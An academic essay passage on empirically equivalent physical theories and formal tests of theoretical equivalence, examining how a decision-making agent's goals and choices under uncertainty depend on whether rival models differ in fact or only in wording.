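*Solving the measurement problem* (Brown and Wallace, 2005) argues that pilot-wave theory and many-worlds theory do not really disagree about which people exist. The physicist David Deutsch had made a similar point, calling pilot-wave theories "parallel-universes theories in a state of chronic denial". The paper's argument starts with a measurement whose result is certain. The wave function then ends up with only one branch, and most physicists would agree that this branch alone represents the result. When the result is uncertain, the wave function ends up with several branches, each just like the single branch in the first case. The particles are in only one of them, but their presence there does not change the others. The empty branches therefore still contain "cells, dust motes, cats, people, wars and the like".

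One can resist the argument by rejecting its starting point. Peter Holland, who wrote a textbook on pilot-wave theory, holds that a branch without particles doesn't represent a definite result even if it is the only branch. Brown and Wallace reply that a cat is a pattern in whatever it is made of, as a wave at sea is a pattern in water. If physicists found complex objects made only of the gluon field, which holds atomic nuclei together, we wouldn't call them unreal for being the wrong sort of stuff.

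Defenders of pilot-wave theory could also deny that the wave function is a thing at all. *Quantum Computing in the de Broglie-Bohm Pilot-Wave Picture* (2010) notes that the problem would disappear if the wave function were a law governing the particles. Brown and Wallace think this unlikely, because the wave function changes over time, could have been different and has a very complicated structure, all of which is typical of physical fields but unusual for laws.

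Valentini agrees that the wave is real but denies that it contains other worlds. In pilot-wave theory, people and equipment consist of particles, so a critic who looks for people in the wave is borrowing an assumption from the rival theory. A pulse of light can follow the same path as a moving body without being one. Similarly, mathematicians can describe the motion of a vibrating string as a sum of simple vibrations, but there is still only one string. Valentini adds that in realistic cases the wave spreads out too much for any compact piece of it to trace an alternative history of the world.

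Whether the agent that counts happy people can merge the theories therefore depends on what a person is. If a person is a pattern that the wave alone can contain, both theories imply two experimenters, and the agent gives both theories the same score. It could then merge them, because they would disagree only about particles, which it doesn't care about. If a person has to consist of particles, the theories differ by one person. The equations don't settle what a person is, so an agent can't apply the test for merging until it has decided what its utility function refers to.

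Valentini also denies that the theories are equivalent. The distribution |ψ|² is a kind of equilibrium, like the even temperature a room eventually reaches, and pilot-wave theory allows other distributions. Particles left over from just after the Big Bang might still be out of equilibrium, and would then violate the usual quantum probabilities. An experimenter could use them to track another particle's path without disturbing its wave. Nobody has found such particles, but the possibility that they exist is a reason to treat the two models as different.

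Yudkowsky's rule for judging simplicity favours many worlds, because the branches follow from an equation that both theories need, while pilot-wave theory's particles require a second equation and starting positions. But some readers of his essay pointed out that in such a huge universe, an observer also needs a great many bits to specify which branch they are in, and these readers disagreed about how many of those bits should count. Alai thinks that none of the current interpretations is good enough to prevail over the others. Pilot-wave theory makes everything depend instantly on everything else, and many worlds conflicts with the very basic belief that there is only one universe. Alai takes comfort in how much the leading theories share, including the shapes of molecules and the structure of atoms. An agent whose goals concern only these shared features can ignore the dispute.

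### Realists who accept merging

Some realists deny that empirically equivalent theories differ in content, at least in physics. Worrall defends structural realism, the view that our best theories capture the structure of the world but not the nature of the things that have that structure. On this view, two empirically equivalent theories are "cognitively indistinguishable", meaning that they have the same content, so Worrall does not need evidence to choose between them.

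This depends on equivalent theories having the same structure, and critics doubt that they always do. Leerhoff (2018), in *Worrall zu Theorienunterbestimmtheit und Strukturenrealismus*, questions whether structural realism escapes underdetermination. Alai cites a similar objection from Holger Lyre, that theories with different structures can account for the same data. Pilot-wave theory and many worlds seem to be an example, since only pilot-wave theory has an equation of motion for particles.

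Profumo avoids the objection by counting as objective only the structure shared by all the theories that fit the observations, such as the correlations in the data, rather than the structure of one successful theory. An agent that accepted this could not treat the number of experimenters as an objective fact, and would have to restate any goal that depended on it.

An agent that accepts structural realism may still be able to keep most of the distinctions that people care about. Worrall counts two theories as empirically equivalent only if they share every consequence expressible in purely observational words. "The missing person is alive" seems to be such a consequence, even if the agent will never be able to check it, and so does "there are people living beyond the horizon". By this standard, and by Quine's, the two stories about the missing person are not equivalent, and neither are the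 two models of the ship. "One experimenter is at home and another is on holiday" also seems to be an observational consequence, so if pilot-wave theory and many worlds differ on whether it is true, Worrall's view gives an agent no reason to merge them.

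## Telling a difference of wording from a difference of fact

Most realists accept that some theories with the same predictions differ only in wording, and conventionalists accept that others differ in fact. To tell these cases apart, philosophers have proposed formal tests, which compare the structure of two theories, and interpretive tests, which also compare what their terms refer to.

Logical equivalence, the strictest formal test, requires two theories to have the same consequences. It is too strict for this purpose, because theories in different vocabularies always fail it, even if one is a translation of the other. The other tests are all meant to allow for translation.

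### Swapping "electron" and "molecule"

In 1975 Quine proposed a looser test, by which two formulations express the same theory if they are empirically equivalent and some reinterpretation of the predicates of one makes it logically equivalent to the other. (A predicate is an expression like "is an electron", which is true of some things and not of others.) For example, exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a theory produces a new theory that contradicts the old one, since it implies that molecules are parts of electrons. But if no report of an observation uses either word, both theories make the same predictions. Quine thought that they were one theory in two wordings, because reading each word as the other in one theory makes it logically equivalent to the other theory.

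Suppose an agent values electrons at 1 each and can fill a box with either three molecules of water or five of hydrogen. A water molecule has ten electrons and a hydrogen molecule has two, so the water is worth 30 and the hydrogen 10, and the agent chooses the water. If the agent adopts the swapped theory but leaves the word "electron" in its utility function, it will count what we call molecules. The water is then worth 3 and the hydrogen 5, so it chooses the hydrogen.

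To avoid this mistake, the agent has to know whether the swapped theory uses words differently or makes a different claim about the world. If the theory comes from people who use "molecule" and "electron" the other way round, the agent should swap the words in its utility function too and keep choosing the water. But someone could use both words in their ordinary sense and claim that molecules are parts of electrons. That person disagrees with chemists about the facts, so the agent has no reason to rewrite its utility function and has to decide whether to believe the claim. Both speakers say the same sentences, so the agent can't tell the two cases apart by comparing sentences alone.

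Magnus (2003), in *Underdetermination and the Problem of Identical Rivals*, discusses a similar swap of "electron" and "proton". He is tempted to read the result as the usual theory in obscure jargon, but notes that Paul Horwich considers such theories false because we should read their words in the ordinary way. Adeel (2015) reports Scott Soames's related view that whatever the swapped theory means in our language, it doesn't mean what our own theory means. Adeel thinks Soames misunderstands Quine on underdetermination. For an agent, both readings are possible, and each calls for a different utility function.

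### When a reinterpretation loses something

Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that Quine's test is too lenient. In one of their examples, restated here in everyday words, the first theory is that exactly one thing exists and it is a box. The second is that exactly one thing exists and it is a full box. Reinterpreting "is a box" as "is a full box" turns the first theory into the second, so the pair passes Quine's test as long as nobody can look inside. But the first theory leaves open whether the box is full, so an agent that values a full box at 1 and an empty one at 0 can be sure of a value of 1 only under the second.

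The result of Quine's test can also depend on which theory we reinterpret. Barrett and Halvorson give a pair of theories that passes in only one direction. Quine thought the test would count the finite and infinite descriptions of a world like Poincaré's heated sphere as equivalent. Magnus doubts this, because the infinite space has no centre, so its description has no predicate that could replace "is the centre of the universe".

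The philosopher Clark Glymour proposed a stricter test, called definitional equivalence. Each theory must be able to define all of the other's terms, and the two theories must have the same consequences once these definitions are added. Barrett and Halvorson illustrate this with two versions of group theory, a branch of algebra. For a similar example with whole numbers and addition, suppose one theory has a name for 0, while another has a term for the opposite of a number. The opposite of *x* is the number that gives 0 when we add it to *x*, and 0 is the number that changes nothing when we add it. Each theory can therefore define the other's term, so this pair passes the test, but the two theories of the box fail it.

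A definition may be of little use to an agent that can't apply it. To find 0 from addition alone, someone has to search the numbers for the one that changes nothing when added. *Defining the mathematical family tree with a minimal programming language* (2026) ranks kinds of equivalence by what an observer can do. An observer who can compare measurement results and act on the comparison treats some descriptions as equivalent. Definitional equivalence is broader and also requires the ability to search through all the elements. An agent with limited computing power could therefore have a correct translation of its utility function but be unable to calculate any values with it.

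LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, compares two theories of an electrical network. One assigns a voltage to each junction, and the other assigns each wire the voltage difference between its ends. If three junctions in a row are at 0, 5 and 12 volts, the wires between them have differences of 5 and 7 volts. LeBrun argues that the theories are probably definitionally equivalent, because we can recover the junction voltages from the wire values once we choose a junction as the reference point. That choice matters to an agent that wants the last junction at 12 volts. Raising all three junctions by 100 volts leaves the wire values unchanged, so the goal can be stated in the wire theory only if it means 12 volts above the reference junction.

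### A happy person and an unhappy one

Glymour's test seems to protect values better than Quine's, but the protection depends on which words the theories share. Barrett and Halvorson compare two theories on which exactly one thing exists, which has a certain property on one theory and lacks it on the other. Suppose the thing is a person and the property is happiness. We can translate each theory into the other by replacing "happy" with "not happy". The pair still fails Glymour's test, because the theories contradict each other in their shared vocabulary and adding definitions can't remove a contradiction. The electron and molecule theories fail for the same reason.

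Now suppose the second theory comes from a community whose word for happy is "blick". According to this theory, there is exactly one person, who is not blick. We can add to the first theory a definition of "blick" as "not happy", and to the second a definition of "happy" as "not blick". Both theories then imply that there is one person who is happy and not blick, so they pass the test. An agent that relied on the test would give a world with one miserable person the same value as a world with one happy person.

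This definition of "blick" is formally correct but gets the meaning of the word wrong. To find the mistake, the agent would have to study how the community uses the word, for instance whether people say it when they laugh or when they cry. The axioms of the two theories don't contain that information.

### Points, lines and categories

Philosophers have also proposed tests more lenient than Glymour's. LeBrun describes two theories of spacetime geometry, one that refers only to points and one that refers only to lines. In the first, a line can be represented by two points on it, and in the second, a point can be represented by two lines that cross there. The theories fail Glymour's test, because defining new predicates isn't enough to turn points into lines. They pass a looser test, Morita equivalence, which also lets us construct new kinds of object from those already in each theory.

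Theories that pass this looser test can disagree about how many things exist. The smallest plane that obeys the usual rules for points and parallel lines has four points and six lines, one for each pair of points. An agent that valued the number of things in the world would assign this plane a value of 4 under a theory that describes it using only points, and 6 under a theory that uses only lines. LeBrun suggests that defenders of the looser test should refuse to count things without specifying a kind, and cites Gottlob Frege's remark that the answer to "How many?" for a deck of cards might be four suits or 52 cards. The agent can avoid the problem the same way, by deciding whether it values points or lines.

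The philosopher Jill North, whom LeBrun discusses, thinks theories like these can contain the same information and still differ about what the world is fundamentally like, and that one may describe reality more directly. LeBrun replies that if scientific practice gives no grounds for preferring points to lines, philosophers are in no better position to choose. If North is right, an agent that values points for their own sake has a reason to keep the theory of points, but it still needs evidence that points are fundamental.

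The most lenient test in LeBrun's ranking is categorical equivalence, which Hans Halvorson and James Weatherall have helped develop. A theory's category of models contains every situation the theory allows and the structure-preserving maps between them. Two theories pass if we can match their situations and maps so that translating a situation into the other theory and back gives one with the same structure as the original. LeBrun's example is a pair of formulations of general relativity, only one of which refers to points of spacetime.

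*Found in Translation* (2025) explains that this test is appealing because physicists usually present a theory as a collection of mathematical structures, not as sentences in a formal language, so there may be no sentences to translate. But the paper also warns that it isn't clear what categorical equivalence shows without some way to define the terms of each theory in the other. Suppose that on one theory there is exactly one person, who is happy, and on another there are exactly two people, a doctor and a patient, who are both miserable. Ignoring who the people are, each theory allows only one situation, and the only map from that situation to itself leaves everyone in place. The theories are therefore categorically equivalent, even though they differ in how many people there are and whether those people are happy.

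### Dualities and what they describe

Physicists have found many dualities, in which two very different theories have the same mathematical structure. *Dualities in Physics* (De Haro and Cinti, 2025) defines a duality as a one-to-one match between the states and quantities of two theories that preserves their values and how they change over time. Philosophers who study dualities mostly agree that such a match doesn't by itself make two theories the same.

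A clear case is a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up or down and tending to line up with its neighbours. Physicists match each grid at a low temperature with one at a high temperature. In units where the magnets lose their overall alignment at about 2.27, a grid at temperature 1 matches one at about 7.3. An agent that wants a cold grid would obviously be wrong to accept a hot one, and a thermometer would show the difference. De Haro and Cinti therefore add the requirement that both theories describe the same part of the world, and that matched states and quantities refer to the same things. If *d* is the match, and *i*₁ and *i*₂ give the thing that each theory's terms refer to, then

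*i*₂(*d*(*s*)) = *i*₁(*s*)

for every state or quantity *s*. Sameness of interpretation in this sense is what the tests for "electron" and "blick" were missing. If the condition holds, an agent that values the things described can give matching states the same value without losing anything.

De Haro and Cinti argue that two theories must match in their mathematics as well as their subject to be equivalent, though some philosophers think only interpretation matters. They imagine someone who stipulates that the letter E stands for the theory of everything. Nobody could use E to calculate the half-life of carbon-14, even though it would have the same subject as the theory itself.

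Whether the condition on interpretation holds depends on how much of each theory we take to describe the world. An internal interpretation covers only the structure that the two theories share. An external interpretation also covers features specific to one of them. De Haro (2021), in *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories*, illustrates the choice with string theory, in which one dimension of space may be a small circle. If we measure its radius *R* in units of the string length, a string's motion around the circle and its winding contribute

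*n*²/*R*² + *m*²*R*²

to the square of its mass. Here *n* measures the string's momentum around the circle, and *m* counts how many times it wraps around. For *n* = 3, *m* = 1 and *R* = 2, this gives 2.25 + 4 = 6.25. If we exchange *n* and *m* and replace *R* with 1/*R*, we get 4 + 2.25, which is also 6.25. All the other masses match too.

Suppose an agent wants the radius to be greater than 1. On an external interpretation, a circle of radius 2 meets the goal and a circle of radius ½ does not. On an internal interpretation, both radii describe the same situation, so the agent has to restate its goal. It could require the larger of *R* and 1/*R* to be greater than 1, but every circle except one with a radius of exactly 1 would meet that goal.

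*Holographic Strange Metals for Philosophers and Physicists* (2025) applies the distinction to a duality in which a black hole in a space with one more dimension corresponds to the behaviour of a metal. The paper argues that an internal interpretation doesn't seem to allow for a real black hole, and that an external interpretation which includes one depends on an arbitrary choice. On the internal interpretation, an agent that wanted to eliminate black holes would have no reason to destroy the metal.

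### When an internal interpretation is justified

De Haro thinks an internal interpretation is justified if the theories describe their whole domain in full detail and no wider theory would break the match between them. Electromagnetism shows why these conditions matter. In empty space, the equations for electric and magnetic fields keep their form if we exchange the two fields and change one sign. De Haro and Cinti point out that the exchange fails wherever there are electric charges, unless magnetic charges also exist. An agent that had modelled only empty space might conclude that "electric" and "magnetic" were interchangeable labels, and would have to withdraw that conclusion once it encountered a charged particle such as an electron.

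Philosophers disagree about how much more is needed. James Read and Thomas Møller-Nielsen want an explicit account of what the two theories jointly describe before anyone treats them as one. Nick Huggett and Christian Wüthrich think that if a theory seems likely to be complete in its domain, equivalence is already the reasonable conclusion. De Haro thinks a person may treat such theories as one but doesn't have to.

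De Haro recommends believing in the common core of the two theories. If each theory implies the core, the core is true whichever theory is true, so a realist can believe it without choosing between them. An agent whose values depend only on the core doesn't need to choose either. But this argument gives no reason to think that the features each theory adds to the core are unreal, so it gives no reason to abandon a goal that depends on them.

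It can also be hard to say what the core contains. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) describes one method as crossing out whatever the two theories don't share. If we crossed out every kind of object not shared by the theories of points and lines, nothing would be left. De Haro and Cinti warn that finding the core usually takes more than deletion. In their example, the core theory has an electromagnetic field but no purely electric or purely magnetic states. An agent whose goal concerned electric fields could therefore look for a related goal about the electromagnetic field before giving up.

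Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, extends this approach beyond dualities. Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, double it repeatedly and drop the whole-number part each time, writing 0 whenever the number is below ½ and 1 otherwise. Starting from 0.3, we get 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. If the starting number is random, the sequence has the same probabilities as a series of fair coin tosses, although the starting number determines all of it. Nolland argues that we should commit mainly to what all such equivalent models share, here the possible sequences and their probabilities, and treat the rest as provisional. On this view, an agent that cared whether the next toss was already settled, as in the early-toss model, should treat its belief about that as provisional. Nolland allows that finer observations might one day distinguish the models, and doesn't conclude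 that the question is meaningless.

### Striking something from the list of what exists

Except in trivial cases such as translations, treating rival theories as identical means giving up the belief that something exists. Frost-Arnold and Magnus made this point about Einstein and absolute motion. Likewise, physicists who treated Schrödinger's theory as equivalent to Heisenberg's had to stop believing in vibrating lumps of charge.

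Frost-Arnold and Magnus give two conditions under which we should not treat rival theories as identical. The future discriminability condition applies when there is evidence that future observations will detect the difference, as physicists expected in the case of neutrinos. The heuristic utility condition applies when the additional posit helps scientists develop the theory. Physicists have often posited a particle for theoretical reasons and taken it seriously long before anyone could detect it. Even a particle that never makes an observable difference can lead them to a better theory.

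Both conditions depend on what scientists know at the time. Newton could not see how mechanics could work without absolute velocity, so he had a theoretical reason to keep it. In the mid-nineteenth century, physicists could reasonably hope to measure the Earth's velocity through the ether. By 1905 both reasons had weakened, so Einstein's argument was good then, though it might not have been a century earlier.

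The conditions can also give different results. Quine imagined two linguists who write manuals for translating an unfamiliar language. Both manuals fit everything the speakers do, but they translate some sentences differently. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Frost-Arnold and Magnus note that nobody expects an instrument that detects meanings, so the future discriminability condition gives no reason to reject his conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to argue, as the linguist Jerrold Katz did, that meanings are useful in the theory of language. If Quine is right and the manuals lead to different actions, an agent that wants to do what a speaker really meant has no correct manual to follow.

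Frost-Arnold and Magnus doubt that any algorithm can settle these cases, so they say that treating rivals as identical is a choice made under uncertainty. Their conditions also concern what science needs, and an agent may value something that science can do without. Valuing it isn't evidence that it exists. But an agent that wrongly rejects it may abandon something it could have protected, whereas a physicist who makes the same mistake about a posit may only delay a discovery.

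### A statue at absolute rest

The temperature agent could not tell a Newtonian universe at rest from one drifting at any constant velocity. Newton's laws relate the accelerations of bodies to the distances between them, and adding the same velocity to every body changes neither.

Suppose an agent wants a statue to be at absolute rest. If the universe is at rest, the agent should keep the statue still relative to the average motion of all matter. If the universe drifts at 200 metres a second, the agent should send the statue at that speed in the opposite direction, moving it 6.3 million kilometres a year relative to that average. We can turn either theory of the universe's motion into the other by reinterpreting every statement about velocity, adding or subtracting the drift. But this turns "at absolute rest" into "moving at 200 metres a second", so an agent that really cares about absolute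 rest can't use the reinterpretation to translate its goal.

Now suppose the agent merges the theories by dropping absolute velocity and keeping only relative velocities and accelerations. Each merged state combines old states that cover every possible absolute velocity of the statue. The agent gave a value of 1 to the old states in which the statue was at rest and 0 to the others, so no single value can be right for all of them. The merged theory has no state of absolute rest, so the statue can no longer meet the agent's goal or fail to meet it.

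The agent can repair its goal in several ways, with very different results.

| Repair | What the agent now wants | What it does with the statue |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a nearby reference body | Rest relative to the ground | Bolts it to a pedestal |
| Choose a cosmic reference | Rest relative to the radiation left over from the early universe | Launches it out of the solar system, at about 370 kilometres a second relative to the Sun |
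| Use a related distinction that survives | No acceleration | Leaves it drifting far from any other mass |
| Return to the reason for the goal | For example, a monument that lasts | Builds it from durable stone on stable ground |
| Average over the old states | An equal chance of success for every velocity | Has no reason to prefer any velocity |
| Drop the goal | Nothing about the statue's motion | Lets its other goals decide |

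Averaging nominally keeps the old goal, but the goal no longer influences the agent's choices. If the agent considered a thousand absolute velocities equally likely, each velocity it could give the statue would have a one in a thousand chance of being right, so the agent would have no reason to choose one over another.

None of the formal tests favours any of these repairs. If the agent wanted absolute rest only so that visitors could walk around the statue, using the pedestal as the reference body gives it everything it wanted. If it wanted absolute rest for its own sake, choosing a reference body changes its goal and keeps only the word "rest". Such an agent might do better to drop the goal and store the original utility function. If physicists came to accept Bohmian mechanics, which requires absolute velocities, the goal would refer to something again, though the agent might still be unable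 to measure the statue's absolute speed.

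## Choosing an action while the question is unsettled

An agent may have to act before it can tell whether two equivalent models differ in fact or only in wording. In the colony ship case, launching is worth 900 if the colony persists beyond the horizon and −100 if the ship vanishes there. Staying home is worth 0 either way, so the better choice depends on which model is true.

### Four policies for the colony

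Frost-Arnold and Magnus distinguish four responses, each of which gives the agent a policy. The agent can merge the models and assign a single value to launching, believe one model on faith, act on the simpler model, or keep both models and weigh them.

An agent that weighs the models needs a probability *p* that the colony persists. Launching costs 100 for certain and gains 1,000 with probability *p*, so the agent should launch if

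1,000*p* − 100 > 0

which holds when *p* is above 0.1.

An agent that merges the models still makes this estimate implicitly, because any value it gives to launching corresponds to some *p*. The midpoint of 400 corresponds to a *p* of ½, and the value of −100, which comes from leaving the colony out of the calculation, corresponds to certainty that the ship vanishes. A verificationist would deny that these values of *p* measure belief in anything, but the agent acts as if they did.

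| Policy | What the agent does | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, dropping the colony | Stays at home | Missing 900, with no colony left in its model to make it reconsider |
| Merge at the midpoint | Launches | Losing 100 because of a probability it never examined |
| Believe one model on faith | Launches or stays, depending on its faith | Losing 100 or missing 900, whatever the odds |
| Act on the simpler model | Launches | Losing 100, and ignoring the other model even when more is at stake there |
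| Keep both and weigh them | Launches if *p* is above 0.1 | Relying on a poor estimate of *p*, or on utilities with different units |

An agent that acts only on the simpler model can choose differently from one that considers both models and gives the simpler one more weight. Suppose the model with the colony is only two bits shorter than its rival, so that *p* is 0.8, and launching reduces value by 850 instead of 100. The first agent expects 1,000 − 850 = 150 and launches, while the second expects 800 − 850 = −50 and stays at home.

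Moral philosophers have examined a similar policy called My Favourite Theory, in which a person who is unsure which moral theory is true follows the most probable one. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that the policy sometimes prescribes a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously. An agent that acts on faith can have a similar problem. Suppose building the ship costs 60 and launching it costs another 40. If the agent builds the ship while it believes in the colony, then switches its faith and cancels the launch, it loses 60 under both models and gains nothing. An agent that kept the same faith or weighed the models at a fixed *p* would avoid this.

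### Putting two models on one scale

The threshold of 0.1 assumes that a unit of utility means the same in both models. If we multiply every utility in the persisting-colony model by *k*, the agent should launch when 900*kp* > 100(1 − *p*), which means

*p* > 1/(9*k* + 1)

With *k* = 10, the threshold falls to about 0.011. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) warns of a similar problem for a learning agent that adds up rewards from several moral theories. If one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. The same mistake here would make *k* a million, and the agent would launch if it thought the colony had a one in nine million chance of persisting.

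We can't infer *k* from what the agent would do if it were certain of one model, because multiplying all the utilities in a model by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans. We can't infer it from the agent's choices under uncertainty either. *The shape of incomplete preferences* points out that scale factors of this kind have exactly the same effects as beliefs. An agent with *p* = ½ and *k* = 1 makes the same choices as one with *p* = 1/11 and *k* = 10, since in both cases a gain in the persisting model exactly offsets an equal loss in the vanishing one.

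An obvious way to fix the scale is to use something that both models contain. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends this approach for moral theories. His character Clara is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. On one theory only pleasure counts, and on the other a unit of beauty is worth as much as a unit of pleasure. Since she values pleasure equally on both, she can use it as a common unit. If *q* is her probability for the theory on which only pleasure counts, an option is worth

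pleasure + (1 − *q*) × beauty

With *q* = 0.7, ten units of beauty are worth three units of pleasure.

Everything that happens at home is the same in both colony models. If a happy life at home is worth 1 in both, and launching deprives people at home of something worth 100 such lives, then *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.1. Comparing values across models is often easier than comparing them across moral theories, because one agent is valuing both models with the same concerns.

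The method can still fail. Tarsney allows that two theories may value pleasure to different degrees, for example if Clara would accept one only as an objective truth and the other only as a description of what people happen to want. Similarly, an agent might value life at home partly for its lasting effects on distant places, which the vanishing model cuts off. If losing those effects halved the value of everything at home in that model, launching would reduce value by only 50 there, and the threshold would fall to about 0.05.

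The shared part can also be ambiguous. In Tarsney's example, Simone is unsure whether to count everyone's interests equally or to give people below some level of wellbeing twice the weight of others. The second theory might double the weight of the badly off or halve the weight of the better off. Tarsney thinks the reasons behind the theory will often settle which. If they don't, the badly off still have a weight *r* between 1 and 2, and the better off have a weight of *r*/2. Suppose Simone finds the theories equally likely and can give 10 units of wellbeing to the better off or 8 to the badly off. Equal weights favour the better off by 2, and the other theory favours the badly off by 8*r* − 5*r* = 3*r*, so she should help the badly off whatever *r* is. If she can give the badly off only 7 units, equal weights favour the better off by 3 and the other theory favours the badly off by 2*r*,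 so she should help the badly off only if *r* is above 1.5.

A third problem is that the scale can depend on which shared outcomes are used to compare the theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, consider someone who is unsure whether to maximise total or average wellbeing. If the two theories assign equal value to worlds with one person, then in a world of billions the differences in value between options are far larger under the total theory, so it almost always determines the choice. If the theories instead assign equal value to worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average theory almost always determines the choice.

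The agent that counts happy people in quantum mechanics has the same difficulty. Running the experiment loses 0.5 in pilot-wave theory and gains 0.5 in many-worlds theory. If a single person before the experiment is worth 1 in both theories, the agent should run it when many worlds is more likely than not. But if the agent instead sets the theories' total values equal after ten such splits, one person in pilot-wave theory is worth as much as 1,024 people in many worlds. Each person in many worlds is then worth 1/1,024, and the agent should run the experiment only if it gives many worlds a probability above 0.999. Both theories describe both situations, so the agent needs a further reason to choose one situation as the standard for comparing values.

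Cotton-Barratt and colleagues want equally probable theories to have equal influence, so they tentatively favour scaling each theory so that the options' values have the same variance. If we applied this to the colony decision alone, a gap of 900 in one model would count as much as a gap of 100 in the other, and the threshold would rise to ½. They prefer to measure the variance over every decision an agent might face, so that some decisions can matter more in one theory than another, but they admit that an agent would often be unable to calculate this. Gustafsson's objection about series of choices applies to variance normalisation too. It is also unclear why models should have equal influence, since an agent that can already compare the colony with lives at home would only lose information by rescaling the models' values.

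### Where the probability can come from

No observation can supply *p*, because equivalent models give every observation the same probability. Statisticians meet this problem when data cannot identify a parameter. A trial of the drug, for example, measures survival rates but not how many patients the drug saves and how many it kills. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) explains that, for any given values of the identifiable part, data do not change the distribution of the rest. The trial can limit how many patients the drug might kill, but within those limits the doctor keeps the probabilities they started with. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) says that anyone who analyses such models must accept this.

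The agent therefore has to get *p* from another source, such as the length of each model's program. With the 20-bit vanishing rule, *p* is about 0.999999, far more than the agent needs to justify launching. It should launch unless the vanishing model's program is at least 3.2 bits shorter than its rival's, which would make the odds against the colony nine to one or worse.

Program length depends on the programming language, so some languages would make the program that much shorter. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the complexity of a particular sequence can differ between two languages by "literally anything".

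Defenders of these priors reply that the choice of language matters less as agents gather data, because agents that start with different languages come to make the same predictions. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) objects that this holds for the ideal method, which no computer can run, but not always for the approximations that a computer can run. For equivalent models, the reply fails even for the ideal method, because two agents can agree on every prediction and still disagree completely about whether the colony exists.

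A poor prior also does less harm in prediction than in choosing between equivalent models. Sterkenburg gives a standard result about an agent that predicts by averaging many hypotheses. If the agent gives the best hypothesis a prior of one in a million, its total score can fall at most 20 bits behind that hypothesis's, however long it goes on predicting. But if the colony model is true and the agent gives it a prior of one in a million, the agent misses another 900 every time it could have launched a ship. Sterkenburg adds that giving every hypothesis some weight is what guarantees good predictions, and that it isn't clear what a preference for simple ones contributes. This supports the empiricist's doubt about trusting simplicity to choose between models that no prediction could tell apart.

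The choice of *p* can decide whether anyone founds the colony. One could still call *p* a convention, since Sterkenburg describes a common view among Bayesians that a prior expresses assumptions with no absolute justification. But it would differ from the choice between two geometries, because an agent on Poincaré's disc builds the same road in either geometry once it translates its values.

Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, considers a more radical answer in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, that all possible worlds are real and the weights in a prior express how much a person cares about each one. It would then matter less that the weights seem arbitrary, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This would also explain why choices don't reveal *p* and *k* separately, since both would measure how much the agent cares. A commenter asked why people shouldn't then care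 only about worlds where everything goes their way. Dai replied that people already care about other worlds too, and don't change this for the same reason they don't give everything infinite utility. A realist who thinks only one world exists would still say an agent can get *p* wrong, even if it never finds out.

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi suggests that for some philosophical questions we should ask which action depends on the answer instead of asking for a probability. In the colony case, if *k* could be anything from 0.1 to 10, the threshold for *p* lies between 0.011 and 0.53. If every language the agent could reasonably choose puts *p* above 0.53, it can launch without settling on exact values for *k* or *p*.

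### Demons and invented stakes

That approach works because the stakes are moderate. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* mentions a case with far higher stakes, in which undetectable demons will torture 3^^^3 people for a year if someone ever says the word "Niblick". Nobody could ever check whether the torture happened. The number 3^^^3 is 3 raised to the power of 3, raised to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s in the tower.

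Suppose the demons add 1,000 bits to a model, which gives it a prior about 10⁻³⁰¹ times that of the model without them. The expected number of victims is still unimaginably large, even after dividing by 10³⁰¹. An agent that weighed the two models without limit would sacrifice almost anything to avoid saying the word. But someone could invent other demons who will torture just as many people if the agent never says it. If this story took one bit less to describe, it would be twice as probable, and the agent would sacrifice almost anything to say the word instead.

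A short description can specify an enormous number, so the stakes of a story can grow much faster than its prior probability shrinks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a moral version of this problem. A person is almost certain of utilitarianism but assigns a probability of one in a million to a theory on which telling a lie is as bad as letting 10¹⁰⁰ people die. In expectation, a lie is as bad as 10⁹⁴ deaths, so the person should not lie even to save billions of lives.

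The agent could avoid this by bounding its utility function. If no outcome can be worse than −1,000,000, the threat from the 1,000-bit demons counts for at most 10⁻²⁹⁵, which the agent can ignore. A 20-bit threat could still count for about as much as one happy life. But an agent close to the bound hardly distinguishes a million victims from a billion, even when it can see them. An upper bound can also affect ordinary decisions. If the colony could be worth no more than 500, the agent would launch only if *p* were above 0.2.

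*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) considers changing how an agent combines evaluations instead, for example by taking their median or discarding the extremes before averaging. With the median, the agent ignores the demons but launches only if *p* is above ½. If it discards the most extreme 5% of the probability at each end, it still ignores the demons, and the threshold for launching rises only to 0.14, but it would also ignore a well-supported 4% chance of a disaster.

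Yudkowsky advises leaving such additions at their prior probability, which keeps the agent from taking the story more seriously just because someone told it vividly. This doesn't solve the problem for an agent with unbounded utility, because even the unaltered prior is too high. He concedes that such cases break the rule in theory but can't think of one where it fails in practice.

The agent could also value only the unobservable things that a model's laws imply, and not any that someone adds to the model. It would then count the colony and ignore the demons, but it would also ignore the missing person's happiness and the patients whom the drug kills, because the laws of physics imply neither. Under a milder rule, the agent would also count added things when evidence about similar cases lets it estimate their probability. Records of other disappearances can support an estimate for the missing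 person, but nobody has any records of demons. The milder rule better fits what most people care about, though people could dispute which cases are similar. An agent that might meet a cleverer story than Yudkowsky's would probably still want a bound on its utility function.

### Whether to keep what cannot be tested

A later discovery might distinguish between the models, so the agent also has to decide how much untestable detail to store. An agent that has deleted the colony from its model could not use such a discovery, because the model would no longer include what the discovery was about.

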